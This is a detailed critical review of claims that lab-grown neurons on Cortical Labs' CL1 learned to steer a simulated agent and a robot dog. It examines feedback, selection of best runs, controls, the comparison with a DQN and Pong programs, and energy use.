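The main alternative explanation is that ordered pulses strengthen connections directly. Since the 1970s, physiologists have used trains of pulses at around 100 Hz to strengthen connections between neurons. The ordered bursts have the same frequency, so they might reinforce whichever pathways had just been active, with predictability playing no role. Zhou and colleagues' wording is closer to this explanation. They write that ordered pulses reinforce activity and random ones induce plasticity, and they never mention the free energy principle.

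The two kinds of feedback also differ in amount. Over four seconds, ordered feedback gives each electrode 40 pulses. Random feedback gives an active electrode between 12 and 100, but only a third of the electrodes are active at a time, so the average across all electrodes is between 4 and 33. A culture might respond to the number of pulses, or to how densely they are grouped, rather than to their predictability.

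Feedback may also contribute little, with the culture's responses changing because of repeated exposure to the three signals, combined with drift. In the Pong experiment, however, cultures with structured feedback did better than cultures without it, which suggests that feedback matters but doesn't explain how. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unconventional computing hardware, describes the Pong loop as "aimed at reducing environmental unpredictability", which is the hypothesis and not a measured result.

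The navigation study doesn't show which explanation is right, because every living culture received the same feedback scheme. Its controls removed the cells or shuffled the decoder to test whether the cells mattered at all.

Schottlender and colleagues came close to running such a test unintentionally. They based their feedback on the free energy principle, with a tenth of a second of 100 Hz pulses as the reward and four seconds of 5 Hz pulses as the "unpredictable" punishment. But unless they varied the timing in a way they don't describe, both signals were regular and therefore predictable, so Friston's account gives little reason to expect the cells to prefer one to the other. Accuracy was lower with feedback than without it in four of the five combinations of encoding and decoding they tried, and rose from 91.9% to 95.6% in the fifth. This fits the free energy account slightly better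 than direct strengthening, but the evidence is very weak because it comes from one culture, some combinations had only one or two sessions, and drift could also have lowered accuracy after the decoder was frozen.

Better tests would be easy to design on a CL1. Experimenters could replace the noise with a fixed pattern that has the same number of pulses. The feedback for both outcomes would then be predictable, so learning should disappear if Friston's free energy account is right and continue if the 100 Hz bursts cause it. They could also keep the noise and replace the bursts with silence. Because silence is easy to predict, the cells should still learn if Friston is right, but they should learn less or not at all if learning depends on direct strengthening by the bursts. Experimenters could also give a culture a recording of another culture's feedback. If it still improved, the feedback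 could not have taught it.

### Did the robot use the same scheme?

Nobody outside Cortical Labs can say how the pulses become steps. Nield writes that the setup in the Honda simulation "was the same" as the robot's, but describes only a chip that stimulates neurons and returns their signals, which almost any experiment of this kind has. A caption in the same article mentions feedback loops of electrical signals but doesn't specify what the signals were or when the cells received them.

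It would have made sense for the company to reuse the scheme, because the software already existed and ran on the company's own machine, and a target on a simple map is much like food on a board. The only addition would have been a way to locate the target. A simulation contains the exact positions of the agent and the food, but a real robot needs a camera, a tracking system or a record of its own movements to work out where the target is. If software did this and passed only "left", "ahead" or "right" to the robot's neurons, their task was as narrow as that of the neurons in the simulation.

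A complete, unedited film would help show whether the robot used the published scheme. With the best published settings, the robot would have to wait at least six seconds between moves, so a route of ten moves would take a minute or more. Nield's remark that the technology is "not particularly fast" fits this pace. If a film shows the robot walking to its target without pausing, either the robot used a different scheme or the film was cut.

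The most important missing detail is how the decoder worked. If it only counted spikes, as in the simulation, the culture's activity determined the direction, but if it learned, as in the Doom demonstration, the software may have done much of the steering. A written protocol would show which decoder was used. *Closed-loop Neuro-robotic Experiments to Test Computational Properties of Neuronal Networks* (2015), a filmed guide to connecting cultured neurons to a robot, is a precedent for publishing one and shows how the experimenters chose their electrodes and their coding and decoding schemes.

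## Did the cells learn to navigate?

The cells may have learned to navigate, but the published figures don't establish it. Cortical Labs has published nothing on whether the robot's neurons improved with practice, so the evidence on learning comes from the simulation study with Honda. In that study's best runs, steering was clearly better at the end than at the start. But most of the improvement came in the last of five episodes, and Zhou and colleagues had picked those runs for their high scores, which can make random change look like progress.

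### Two stages and four groups

All 26 cultures controlled the same kind of agent on the same six-by-six board. They differed in their cells and in how long they played.

| Group | Stage | Cultures | Neurons | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | cortical and hippocampal, in a silicone ring | one episode of 30 steps |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | cortical and hippocampal, on astrocytes | one episode of 30 steps |
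| 3 | 2 | 5 | cortical only | one episode of 150 steps |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | cortical only | five episodes of 30 steps, with two-minute rests |

The software reset the board before each episode so that food appeared in the same series of positions. Later episodes were therefore no easier than earlier ones.

In the first stage, the team searched broadly for good stimulation settings. It tried four values each for the minimum and maximum frequency, and three each for the current, the pulse width, the tick rate and the number of ticks per step, for a total of 1,296 combinations. A result counted as a top performance if it beat 99% of the scores from simulated random spikes. About 13 of the 1,296 settings would pass this test by luck, so the team needed a second stage to rule them out.

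For the second stage, the team kept one minimum frequency, all four maximum frequencies and two values for each of the other four properties, which left 64 settings (1 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). It tried each setting four times, on ten new cultures with a different mix of cells and an improved electrode layout. If a setting still worked after these changes, its earlier success was probably not a fluke of one batch.

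Zhou and colleagues then identified twelve settings with which the cultures consistently did better than the baselines. These are every combination of three maximum frequencies, two pulse widths and two tick rates, with everything else fixed. It would be surprising to get a complete set of combinations if each setting had been tested and selected individually. The team more likely chose the best values of each property and counted the combinations, in which case some of the twelve may have worked much better than others.

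### Which settings worked?

| Property | Values tested | Values in the best twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | 2, 3, 4, 5 Hz | 4 Hz |
| Maximum frequency | 40, 60, 80, 100 Hz | 40, 60, 80 Hz |
| Current | 1, 2, 2.5 microamperes | 2.5 microamperes |
| Pulse width | 40, 80, 160 microseconds | 40, 80 microseconds |
| Tick rate | 1, 2, 4 per second | 1, 2 per second |
| Ticks per step | 2, 4, 8 | 4 |

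To find out which properties mattered most, the team trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program, to predict from a setting's six values whether it would score in the top 1% of the first stage. The team then used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The maximum frequency had the most influence, and moderate values of 40 to 60 Hz did best. Stronger current, shorter pulses and faster steps also helped.

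More speed helped only up to a point. The fastest setting in the search allowed half a second per step, while the twelve best allowed two or four seconds.

Several of the best values were at the edge of the range tested. The team tried no current above 2.5 microamperes, no pulse shorter than 40 microseconds and no maximum frequency below 40 Hz, so better settings may lie just outside those limits. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and say they limited the search to keep it practical.

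### Scores against a recording

The team compared the cultures with two kinds of baseline that could not adapt. One chose moves using simulated random spikes, and the other replayed spontaneous activity recorded from cultures. The best runs scored 3.6 times as high as the replayed activity in Group 3 and 5.6 times as high in Group 4. They also beat a DQN that had taken the same number of steps, but by a much smaller margin.

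A recording can't respond to pulses, so margins of this size suggest that the cells' live responses mattered. But the margins don't show that the cells learned, since a culture with a lucky arrangement of cells would beat the recording from the first step. The multiples are also large partly because the recording, which didn't respond to the food, scored so low.

### Why might rest help?

Groups 3 and 4 both took 150 steps in a run, but Group 4, which rested for two minutes after every 30 steps, performed better. Zhou and colleagues find this especially interesting because it could mean that the cells benefit from spreading out their practice, as people and animals often do. They also note that Group 4 improved only from the third episode, and ask whether a slower biological process was at work.

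One simpler explanation is fatigue. In *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays*, Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006) stimulated a culture through one electrode once a second for an hour and through another once a minute. The culture's responses to the first electrode weakened, then recovered after the team swapped the two rates. With the best settings in the navigation study, 150 steps without a break take 15 to 30 minutes, long enough for responses to fade in a similar way.

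The software may also have favoured Group 4. It measures the culture's usual activity before each episode, so five times per run in Group 4 but only once in Group 3. If that activity drifts, the decoder in Group 3 uses an outdated baseline. A new episode also frees an agent stuck against the barrier.

The two groups also contained different cultures, with only five in each, so one or two unusually responsive cultures could alone produce the difference. Running both schedules on the same cultures would be a fairer comparison.

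### Agreement over five episodes

The score is a noisy measure of steering, since food found by accident is worth as much as food found by following the signal. Agreement, the share of steps on which the move matched the signal, is better. Zhou's team reports it for Group 4, in percentages that here include the control without cells:

| Runs | Ep. 1 | Ep. 2 | Ep. 3 | Ep. 4 | Ep. 5 | Slope per episode |
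|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 39.3 | 32.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 | 52.8 | +3.3 |
| Top 5% | 36.7 | 35.8 | 36.6 | 39.8 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
| Top 10% | 35.5 | 35.2 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 42.0 | +1.6 |
| Bottom 1% | 21.4 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 15.9 | −1.2 |
| No cells (matched to top 1%) | 6.6 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 9.3 | +0.5 |

The slope is from the best-fitting straight line through the five values. In the top 1%, it is 3.3 percentage points per episode, but only 0.3 points per episode if the line is fitted to the first four episodes. Agreement was slightly lower in the fourth episode than in the first. Nearly all of the rise in this group therefore depends on the fifth episode.

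The top 1% is also a small group. Its averages are all exact multiples of 1/392, which fits 14 runs (each one trial on one culture) with 28 scored steps per episode. Five cultures and 256 trials would give 1,280 runs, and 1% of that is about 13. Zhou and colleagues describe the groups as the top parameter sets, but they probably ranked single runs, because 1% of 64 settings is less than one. Out of 28 steps, the average run in the group got 11 right in the first episode, 9 in the second and almost 15 in the fifth.

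With 392 steps, sampling error moves an average by about 2.4 points in either direction. The differences among the first four episodes may be mostly noise, but the 14-point jump in the fifth is too large for that. About three quarters of the runs in the group had slopes of 1.6 points or more, so one or two exceptional runs don't explain the jump either.

The results look slightly more encouraging in the wider groups. Over the first four episodes, agreement rose by 1.0 point per episode in the top 5% and by 0.9 in the top 10%, so the improvement had begun by the fourth. Both groups include the top 1%, so they can't independently confirm its result. Without those runs, agreement still rose from about 36% to 41% in the 49 or so runs just below the top 1%, and from about 34% to 40% in the next 60. More than a hundred runs therefore had a late rise, although it was much smaller than in the best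 14.

### Could the signal have arrived without the cells?

Zhou and colleagues cite the chip's layout as evidence that the cells learned, since only the culture can carry the signal from the central electrodes to the region for the correct move. The encoder and decoder stay fixed, unlike the Doom decoder Buntz described, so the team attributes any improvement to the cells.

The team presents two competing hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, the move is independent of the signal and agreement stays at chance. Under the alternative, agreement exceeds chance and increases over time, which the team regards as a sign of learning. They omit a third possibility, that the culture's responses depend on the signal and change by themselves, without the feedback teaching the cells anything. This would also contradict the null hypothesis.

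The team replayed the game on chips that held the nutrient liquid but no neurons, to check that the electronics alone couldn't solve the task. Agreement stayed between about 7% and 11% in every comparison. This is oddly far below the one in three expected by chance, since a chip with no information about the food should do as well as a random guess.

The likely explanation is that the agent on these chips was stuck. Chance is one in three for an agent that picks each move equally often, but an agent with a fixed habit can do better or worse:

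- If it always turns right, the food is in turn on its right, ahead, on its left and behind. A right turn is correct for both "right" and "behind", so agreement is 50%, although the agent senses nothing and never leaves its square.
- If it always turns left, agreement is 25%.
- If it always moves forward, it reaches the barrier within five steps. Food is never beyond the barrier, so every step after that is wrong.

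The chips without cells fit the last case. They averaged two or three correct steps out of 28, about as many as an agent might make on its way to the barrier. Their median slope was exactly zero, as a mechanical habit would also produce when every episode has the same food positions. With no neurons there should be almost no spikes to count, and the software may have chosen the same move each time a count was tied. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the low figure, so this is an inference.

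The control still has some value because the CL1 counts spikes while it delivers pulses, and the electronics could mistake a pulse for a spike. If these errors had been enough to steer the agent, the chips without cells would have steered it too. But almost any varied activity would do better than an agent stuck at a wall, so the control can't show whether the cells learned or merely responded. Agreement figures for the replayed recordings would be more informative, as would a test on living cultures with a drug that blocks changes in their connections.

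The same reasoning applies to the bottom 1%. Hitting the barrier lowers the score, so the lowest-scoring runs probably contain many agents that kept walking into it, which would lower their agreement. Zhou and colleagues interpret the group's falling agreement as biological adaptation in an unhelpful direction, but a growing habit of moving forward could equally explain it.

### What the shuffled decoder can show

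When the team shuffled the decoder in each of the five possible wrong ways, average agreement in the fifth episode dropped from 53% to 29%, and the slope became slightly negative. The team concludes that success depends on assigning the regions correctly.

The average, however, could not have come out any other way. On any given step, the region that wins is assigned to the correct move in exactly two of the six possible assignments, including the true one. The six agreement values therefore always add up to 2, and the average of the five wrong ones is

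(2 − a) / 5

where a is the agreement under the true assignment. For a = 0.528 this gives 0.294, the published value. Whenever true agreement rises, for whatever reason, the shuffled average has to fall at a fifth of the rate. The significant difference between the two slopes is thus a product of arithmetic and adds no evidence for learning.

The individual shuffles are more useful, especially the swap of left and right, which preserved most of the improvement. The gap between true and swapped agreement indicates how well the cultures could tell the two turning signals apart. In the top 1%, the gap was 6 points in the first episode, 2 to 3 points in the next three, and 12 in the fifth. In the top 10%, it was 1 point or less in the first three episodes, 1.5 in the fourth, and 4 in the fifth.

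The late appearance of some sense of left and right is one of the better signs of learning in the data, because a culture that was just becoming more likely to move forward would not show it. However, the effect is small and comes from runs that the team had selected for success.

### What picking the best runs does

The team sorted the runs into top and bottom groups by score, then compared the agreement slopes of those same runs. Score and agreement are closely related because an agent that follows the signal finds more food. This creates a problem that Zhou and colleagues do not discuss, and it is serious because cultures drift.

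Suppose 1,280 people stand side by side and each takes a step forwards or backwards at random, five times. If we then rank them by their average position over the five rounds, the top group will have moved forwards and the bottom group backwards, even though every step was random. Cultures whose responses wandered at random would likewise produce a top group with rising agreement and a bottom group with falling agreement, which is the pattern in the study's results.

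Drift of this kind is not hypothetical. Wagenaar's team tried to change the responses of cortical cultures with several patterns of stimulation. It compared the hour after stimulation with the hour before, and also compared that earlier hour with the one preceding it, when nothing had happened. In nearly all the protocols, the changes after stimulation were no larger than the changes that occurred spontaneously. The only exception was a small effect in cultures with extra magnesium, which quiets the bursts of activity that sweep through a whole culture. (The original paper credited a different method of quieting the bursts, an error that Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2007), in *Correction*, put right.)

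Zhou's significance tests don't remove the selection problem. The team shuffled runs between the groups 2,000 times and almost never got a difference in slope as large as the real one. The groups therefore differ by more than random assignment would produce, but the team had assigned the runs by score, so even drifting cultures would probably pass the test.

On the other hand, simple drift does not fit the data very well. In the walking example, the top group's average position rises fastest at the start and then levels off, in the ratio 5 : 9 : 12 : 14 : 15 over the five rounds. Agreement in the best runs instead stayed flat for three or four episodes and then climbed. Drift should also produce upward and downward slopes of similar size, but the rise in the top 1% was almost three times as steep as the fall in the bottom 1%. For the top and bottom 10%, it was only 1.6 times as steep. A flat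 stretch and a final jump could arise by chance if the team had ranked the runs mainly by their last episode, but the team describes the score as a total over all the steps.

Testing new cultures also strengthens the study. The team found promising settings with 16 cultures, then used those settings to get good scores in ten others, which selection in the first stage cannot explain. But a fixed response could also produce high scores compared with the baselines in the new cultures. The evidence for rising agreement comes only from the five cultures in Group 4. The tables pool these five, so a single responsive culture could have supplied most of the 14 best runs.

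Selection probably accounts for some of the difference between the top and bottom groups, but it's hard to say how much. The team tried every setting four times, so it could find out without another experiment. It could choose the best settings using two of the repeats, then measure the slope for those settings in all the runs from the other two. Any rise that remained would not be due to the choice of runs.

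### Why did each run start near chance?

The cultures in Group 4 already had experience when they played their best runs. If 256 trials on five cultures produced the 1,280 runs, each culture played about 250 times. The team presented the settings in mixed order, with two minutes of rest between trials, the same as between episodes. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn that the effects of one setting may have carried over into the next.

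The equal rests also make the improvement hard to explain. The culture gets a two-minute break before each new trial, just as it does between episodes, and only the pulses are different. An improvement that builds up over five episodes must survive these breaks, so it should also carry over into the next trial. After hundreds of trials, the culture's first episodes should be well above chance, yet even the top 10% of runs began at about 35%.

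The cells may have learned something specific to the exact pulses, which became useless when the current or frequency changed, or each new setting may have overwritten what the last one had taught. Either is possible, but many of the 64 settings were very similar. All of them used 4 Hz for "left", and many pairs differed in only one property, such as a current of 2 or 2.5 microamperes. Random drift would explain the poor starts more simply, because it would not be expected to carry progress from one trial to the next. The team could look for lasting effects by plotting first-episode agreement against the number of trials a culture had already completed.

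### Does the change count as learning?

Zhou and colleagues define learning as driving a culture to adapt so that its measured performance on a task improves. This definition is demanding because "driving" means the stimulation has to cause the improvement. The study can't show that feedback was the cause because it had no living cultures without feedback for comparison.

The team also compared maps of activity on the chip from an example run. In the first episode, most of the activity was near the encoding electrodes, and by the fifth it had spread across the decoding regions. This change in the network fits the idea that signals had begun taking new routes, but a culture that had merely become more excitable after several minutes of pulses might look much the same.

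Wagenaar's team used a stricter standard for plasticity, counting only changes that electrical stimulation had caused and that lasted about an hour or more, since lasting changes are the ones relevant to memory. The navigation study can't meet this standard because, with the best settings, a whole run of five episodes takes 23 to 38 minutes including rests, and its team did not test later whether a culture had kept its skill. Zhou and colleagues themselves avoid the word "memory", and Nield says one of the questions the researchers want to study next is how such chips retain information.

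Researchers have disputed for decades whether cultures like these can learn at all. In 2006, Wagenaar and colleagues knew of no main positive result that a second group had confirmed in print. A 2015 review, *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity in Invertebrates*, still calls the question controversial, partly because cultures change so much on their own that it is hard to design stimulation with a reliable effect.

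More recent reviewers are more confident. Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* that cultured networks show "robust capabilities for learning and memory formation". Their evidence includes some of the early experiments that Wagenaar's team had found unconfirmed, but also later work and a series of closed-loop studies, among them Cortical Labs' Pong experiment. It is therefore reasonable to expect that neurons on a chip can learn something under the right conditions. That makes learning a more plausible explanation for the late rise in Group 4, but a test is still needed to show whether the feedback caused the rise.

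If the cells did learn, they learned only to match three signals to three moves. The task did not require them to remember where they had been, plan a route or represent the board, so "following a signal" would describe it better than "navigating". Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose a simple task to separate the problem of encoding from the difficulty of the environment, and they say it is unknown whether the method would work with richer, continuous input.

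## Did the cells beat AI software, and do they use less energy?

The cells beat one small AI program at one simulated task when both had the same limited number of moves to learn from. The program could catch up with more practice, which would take a computer about a second, and a three-line rule would have steered better than the cells from the first move. Nobody has shown that the cells use less energy for the task, and a rough calculation suggests that they use more. The evidence comes from the simulation study with Honda and an older experiment with Pong. Cortical Labs appears not to have published a comparison with AI or a power measurement for the robot dog.

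### How a DQN learns

A DQN learns to estimate how much reward each possible move will bring, including rewards that come later. Its first estimates are random. After each move, it compares its estimate for that move with

r + γ × (the highest estimate for any move in the new situation)

where r is the reward it has just received and γ is a number, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. It then adjusts the connections in a small artificial neural network to bring the estimate closer to this sum. Most of the time it picks the move with the highest estimate, but on some steps it moves at random, in case another move turns out better. Suppose the food is on the left. A left turn may earn nothing in itself, but it puts the food straight ahead, where "forward" has a high estimate, so the estimate for turning left rises too.

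### The contest on the grid

Zhou and colleagues gave their DQN a single hidden layer (the layer between input and output) of eight units. If the sensor reading was its only input, the network had 43 adjustable numbers. The team tried about 9,500 combinations of settings, such as how strongly each experience changes the network and how often the program moves at random. They optimised these settings for 150 steps of training, the same short time that the cultures had.

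The team then compared the best-scoring share of the cultures' settings with the same share of the DQN's. The cultures scored 1.18 times as high when they played 150 steps without a break, and 1.25 times as high when they played five episodes of 30 steps with rests. Both differences were statistically significant. Every DQN setting the team tested needed at least 20 episodes, or 600 steps, to equal the cultures' score after five episodes.

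The contest was harder for the DQN because it could learn from each experience only once, as it happened. The DQN that became famous for playing Atari games in 2015 stored its past moves in a "replay buffer" and went over them many times, so it learned more from the same experience. Zhou's team left the buffer out to match the cultures, which also go through each step once. That is a reasonable way to make the procedures equal, but it reduces how much the DQN can learn from a given amount of experience, which is what the contest measures.

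Other conditions made it harder for the cells. The DQN presumably received the exact sensor reading and the size of the reward. The cultures received pulses and a signal that showed only whether the reward was positive. Their moves also had to be read from a noisy count of spikes. These limits make the cells' 18 or 25% margin over the DQN more impressive.

Two further differences are harder to judge. Each DQN normally starts with random connections, while each culture had probably already played up to about 250 trials with other settings. The cultures' first episodes were close to chance, so this earlier practice may not have helped them much. Comparing only the top share of each group also favours the group whose scores vary more, because more of its best results will be lucky, and living cultures vary a great deal. The appendix on the DQN doesn't state whether the score for each setting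 came from one run or an average of several. If it was an average, that would have removed much of the DQN's luck but not the cultures'.

### A rule of three lines

A programmer who knew what the sensor readings meant could write this rule in a minute:

- If the reading is −1, turn left.
- If the reading is 0, go forward.
- If the reading is +1, turn right.

The study defines these moves as correct, so an agent following the rule would have 100% agreement from the first step. The cultures' best runs reached 53% in their fifth episode. Two random squares on the board are four moves apart on average, so the agent should find food several times in every 30 steps, even allowing for turns. It would also never walk into the barrier.

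The rule doesn't learn anything, because the programmer has already worked out what to do. Beating the cultures with it would therefore not show that they learn badly, but the rule does show that there was little to learn in the task.

A program that learns with a table would be a fairer opponent. It would store nine estimates, one for each combination of reading and move, and update them from experience as a DQN does. In 150 steps it could try each combination about 17 times on average, and updating one estimate would not change the others, as it can in a neural network. It might well learn this task faster than a DQN.

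Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the task doesn't need a program as powerful as a DQN. They left out tables and fixed rules because they consider them "insufficient for capturing the complex learning dynamics" of biological and artificial neural networks. An opponent that also learns by adjusting a network makes sense as a reference for how difficult the task is and how much the cultures had learned, which is what they wanted. But their reason for leaving out the simpler methods is much weaker when the claim is that cells outperform AI. Someone who needs an agent to find food on a board would use whichever method works best, and the study did not test the two simplest ones.

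### Experience, time and best score

On 31 October, the Russian technology site iXBT Live published *Ученые создали робопса под управлением клеток мозга человека* (2026), whose title means "Scientists have created a robot dog controlled by human brain cells". The full headline adds that the dog learned four times faster than computer AI. The factor of four comes from the simulation, where no dog took part, and it counts episodes of practice, not time. (Thompson's headline about machines that "outsmart AI" refers to the separate HIVE system, which Cortical Labs also compared with a DQN.)

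"Better than AI" can refer to the experience needed, the time on the clock or the best score reached, and the results differ for each:

| | Cultures | DQN | Three-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience needed for the cultures' score | 150 steps | at least 600 steps | none |
| Time for that experience | 23 to 38 minutes | about a second (estimate) | none |
| Best score with long training | unknown | about 0.75 of the maximum | not tested |

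The cultures' time is for the best settings and includes rest periods. The DQN's time is based on the assumption that a computer can simulate and learn from 500 steps a second, a cautious estimate for a network this small. If 600 steps are enough, the DQN would match the cultures in less than a thousandth of the time.

To find the best score DQNs could reach, the team trained them for up to 1,000 episodes, 200 times the original limit, using both the original settings and new ones chosen for long training. Their scores levelled off at about 0.75 of the highest achievable reward. The team doesn't explain the gap. Part of it may come from moves the DQNs still make at random. The maximum may also be based on an agent that knows where the food is and takes the shortest route, while an agent that only follows the strongest odour sometimes has to make extra turns. In that case, 0.75 could be close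 to the best any agent can do with this sensor.

Zhou's team notes that the cultures' scores had not levelled off either, so their best possible score is unknown. With more episodes, the cultures might have kept improving, or they might have tired or drifted, as cultures often do. The team has not reported a run longer than 150 steps.

Needing less experience is an advantage on a physical robot, where each move takes time and wears out parts, while a simulated step takes almost no time. But the cells are slow. With the faster of the best settings, they need six seconds per step for pulses and feedback, plus eight minutes of rest over five episodes. If 600 steps were enough for the DQN, the cells would finish first only on a robot that took more than about three seconds per move. An engineer could also train the DQN in a simulation and then transfer it to the robot, though what a program learns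 in simulation doesn't always work in the real world.

### The same contest at Pong

Cortical Labs had compared cells with software before. Habibollahi and colleagues presented a first version at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022, *Biological Neurons vs Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues followed with a longer version in 2024, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*. Three of that paper's five authors, including Kagan, worked for Cortical Labs during the research, and Kagan owned shares in the company. The journal version, *Dynamic Network Plasticity in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues), came out in August 2025.

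The cells played a simplified Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. The team ran 174 sessions with human neurons grown from stem cells and 110 with neurons from mouse embryos. Sessions lasted 20 minutes and averaged about 69 rallies, so the team gave each AI program 70 rallies to learn from. The programs were a DQN and two others, A2C and PPO, which adjust the probability of each move directly. The team trained 150 copies of each program, starting from different random connections.

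The cultures reached the highest average hits per rally, and both kinds played significantly longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. None of the programs improved significantly on this measure. The programs did better in some other comparisons. With one type of input, A2C and PPO hit the ball more often than the human cells in the first five minutes. With two types, A2C significantly increased its share of long rallies. The human cells improved the most relative to their starting point, but a low starting point makes relative improvement look larger.

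The cultures beat the three programs over seventy rallies, when the software had barely begun to learn. In that short contest, the programs also moved the paddle more than the cells did, which the team interprets as a sign of more random play. In longer runs, all three programs kept improving and overtook the cultures, taking up to tens of thousands of rallies. The cultures' win supports the claim that the cells needed less experience, but it is little evidence of which side plays Pong better.

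The team anticipated one objection, that the programs might be slow because they had to make sense of an image of 1,600 pixels, while the cells got a simple signal through eight electrodes. It therefore tested two simpler inputs. But according to the published description, both left out something that the cells were told:

| Player | Input | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures | the ball's position relative to the paddle | nothing essential |
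| Programs, image | the difference between two successive images | little, but the program had to learn to read it |
| Programs, ball and paddle | the change in their coordinates since the last image | where the ball and paddle were |
| Programs, ball only | the ball's position | where the paddle was |

A change in coordinates shows how fast the ball is moving but not whether it is above or below the paddle. A program given only the ball's position can't determine this either, and the correct move depends on it. These two versions had no hidden layers, and the paper describes no memory that could have kept track of the paddle. If the description is accurate, no program received what the cells had, a short signal sufficient to choose the correct move, so the tests with simpler inputs can't rule out the objection. The programs did worse with these inputs than with the image, as one would expect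 if essential information was missing. The team has published its code, so other researchers can check this and rerun the contest with the ball's position relative to the paddle.

The paper lists other limits. The team could not try every combination of settings, but the conclusion held when it varied several of them. It also did not test model-based programs, which learn how the game works, can practise on their own predictions and often need less experience.

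Khajehnejad and colleagues also describe the DQN as known for low sample efficiency, meaning it needs a lot of experience, and A2C and PPO outperformed it in their tests. The DQN is therefore a weak choice as the only opponent in the later study with Honda, whose main claim is about how much experience each side needed.

The team also wrote a program based on active inference, an approach derived from Friston's free energy principle, and reports that it learned faster than the standard programs. If software can close part of the gap by learning differently, the cells' advantage may come from how they learn rather than from being alive.

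### What 22.7 watts includes

Zhou and colleagues collected 96,186 power readings from 67 CL1 machines over two days. The median was 22.7 watts, and 98% of the readings were between 10.6 and 25.5 watts. The readings cover the hardware that supports the cells and exchanges signals with them. Using figures from a paper on the carbon footprint of recommender systems, the team compares this with 579 to 641 watts for a typical workstation with a GPU, the type of chip developers use to train large AI models. That is 26 to 28 times the CL1's median.

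That ratio doesn't compare energy use on the same task, for two reasons. First, a network with 43 adjustable numbers doesn't need a GPU. Choosing a move takes a few dozen multiplications, which a chip costing a dollar or two could do. Even for Pong, with larger networks, Khajehnejad's team ran its programs on a quad-core Intel Core i5, an ordinary PC processor.

The second is that watts measure how fast a machine uses energy, and the total also depends on how long it runs:

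energy (joules) = power (watts) × time (seconds)

A CL1 that draws 22.7 watts for a 23-minute run uses about 31,000 joules. If the DQN needed 600 steps to reach the same score and ran at 500 steps a second, it would finish in 1.2 seconds. Even on the workstation that draws the most power in the comparison, at 641 watts, it would use about 770 joules, roughly a fortieth of the CL1's total.

The conclusion hardly depends on the assumed speed. The workstation would take 49 seconds to use as much energy as the CL1, so the DQN would use less energy at any speed above about 12 steps a second. Even if it needed ten times as many steps, it would still use less at 500 steps a second. Running it on a laptop would take even less energy.

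The search for good settings used far more energy than any single run. If the study's 4,000 hours of interaction are hours on individual machines, the CL1s used about 90 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a household in a rich country uses in a week or so. One run of 150 steps for each of the 9,500 DQN settings would take the workstation about 48 minutes and half a kilowatt-hour. (The team's real total for the DQN was higher, since it also trained some for much longer.)

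Unlike a computer, the CL1 can't be switched off between tasks, because it has to keep its cells warm and supplied. This takes about half a kilowatt-hour a day at the median power. The 31,000 joules don't include this energy between tasks, or the energy used to mature the cultures for 60 days before their first test, make the nutrient medium and run the laboratory.

### Why the brain's 20 watts is no guide

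Much of the enthusiasm for living computers comes from the human brain's low power use, an estimated 10 to 20 watts. Nield opens by saying that the brain needs far less power than AI, but adds that living computers are not yet particularly efficient.

The human brain uses 20 watts to run about 86 billion neurons, or roughly a quarter of a billionth of a watt each. If cultured neurons use about as much, 100,000 of them need around 23 millionths of a watt. The CL1 draws a million times as much, so almost all of its power goes to the electronics, heating and other support. It uses slightly more power than a whole human brain, but its culture has less than a hundred-thousandth as many neurons.

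The 20-watt figure for a brain excludes the energy that the heart, lungs and gut use to keep it warm and supply it with oxygen and sugar. Machines have to do this work for a culture, and the culture's energy total includes the power they use.

The gap could narrow in machines with many more neurons. Doubling the number of cells should not double the power for the processor or the pumps, so a larger machine could use much less energy per neuron. But more neurons are useful only if they can do more, and nobody has shown how the performance of such cultures grows with their size.

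Estimates of the brain's computing power don't transfer to cultures either, because a culture lacks the brain's connections and so doesn't have a proportional share of its ability. Zhou's team cites a figure of about one exaFLOPS, or a billion billion arithmetic operations a second, for the brain. Divided evenly among the brain's neurons, that would give a culture of 100,000 neurons more than a trillion operations a second. But with the twelve best settings, the cultures took two to four seconds to choose one of three moves, and even in the fifth episode of the best runs they were wrong almost half the time.

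The team rejects comparisons based on operations per watt. Neurons don't do arithmetic step by step as a processor does, and nobody yet knows exactly how they compute.

### Is there a benchmark?

Comparing energy per task avoids this problem, because both sides have to reach the same result, however they compute it. No such benchmark seems to exist for cultured neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (18 October 2026), an article about the Singapore rack, notes that Cortical Labs promotes the CL1 as using a fraction of the energy of other technologies but has released no side-by-side test against silicon. It is a minor source, but Zhou's paper is consistent with it, describing fair energy benchmarks as something for the future.

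In March, the Czech Technical University (2026) announced *A Benchmarking Framework for Embodied Neuromorphic Agents*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Neuromorphic machines use electronics modelled on the nervous system. The framework is meant to compare robots by speed, reliability, safety and energy use, and a test of living cells could use the same measures.

Cortical Labs and Honda could make a first energy comparison without growing another culture. They already have power readings for the CL1 and records of how long each run took. They would only need to measure how much electricity an ordinary computer uses while a DQN, a nine-number table and the three-line rule each reach the cultures' score.

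## Was this the first robot steered by living brain cells?

No. In 2000, researchers connected the brain of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a small robot and used its signals to steer the robot. Since then, neurons grown on electrodes have controlled simulated animals, a drawing arm and wheeled robots. In August 2025, a team in California used signals from lab-grown human brain tissue to make a robot dog turn.

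### Steve Potter's simulated animals and robots

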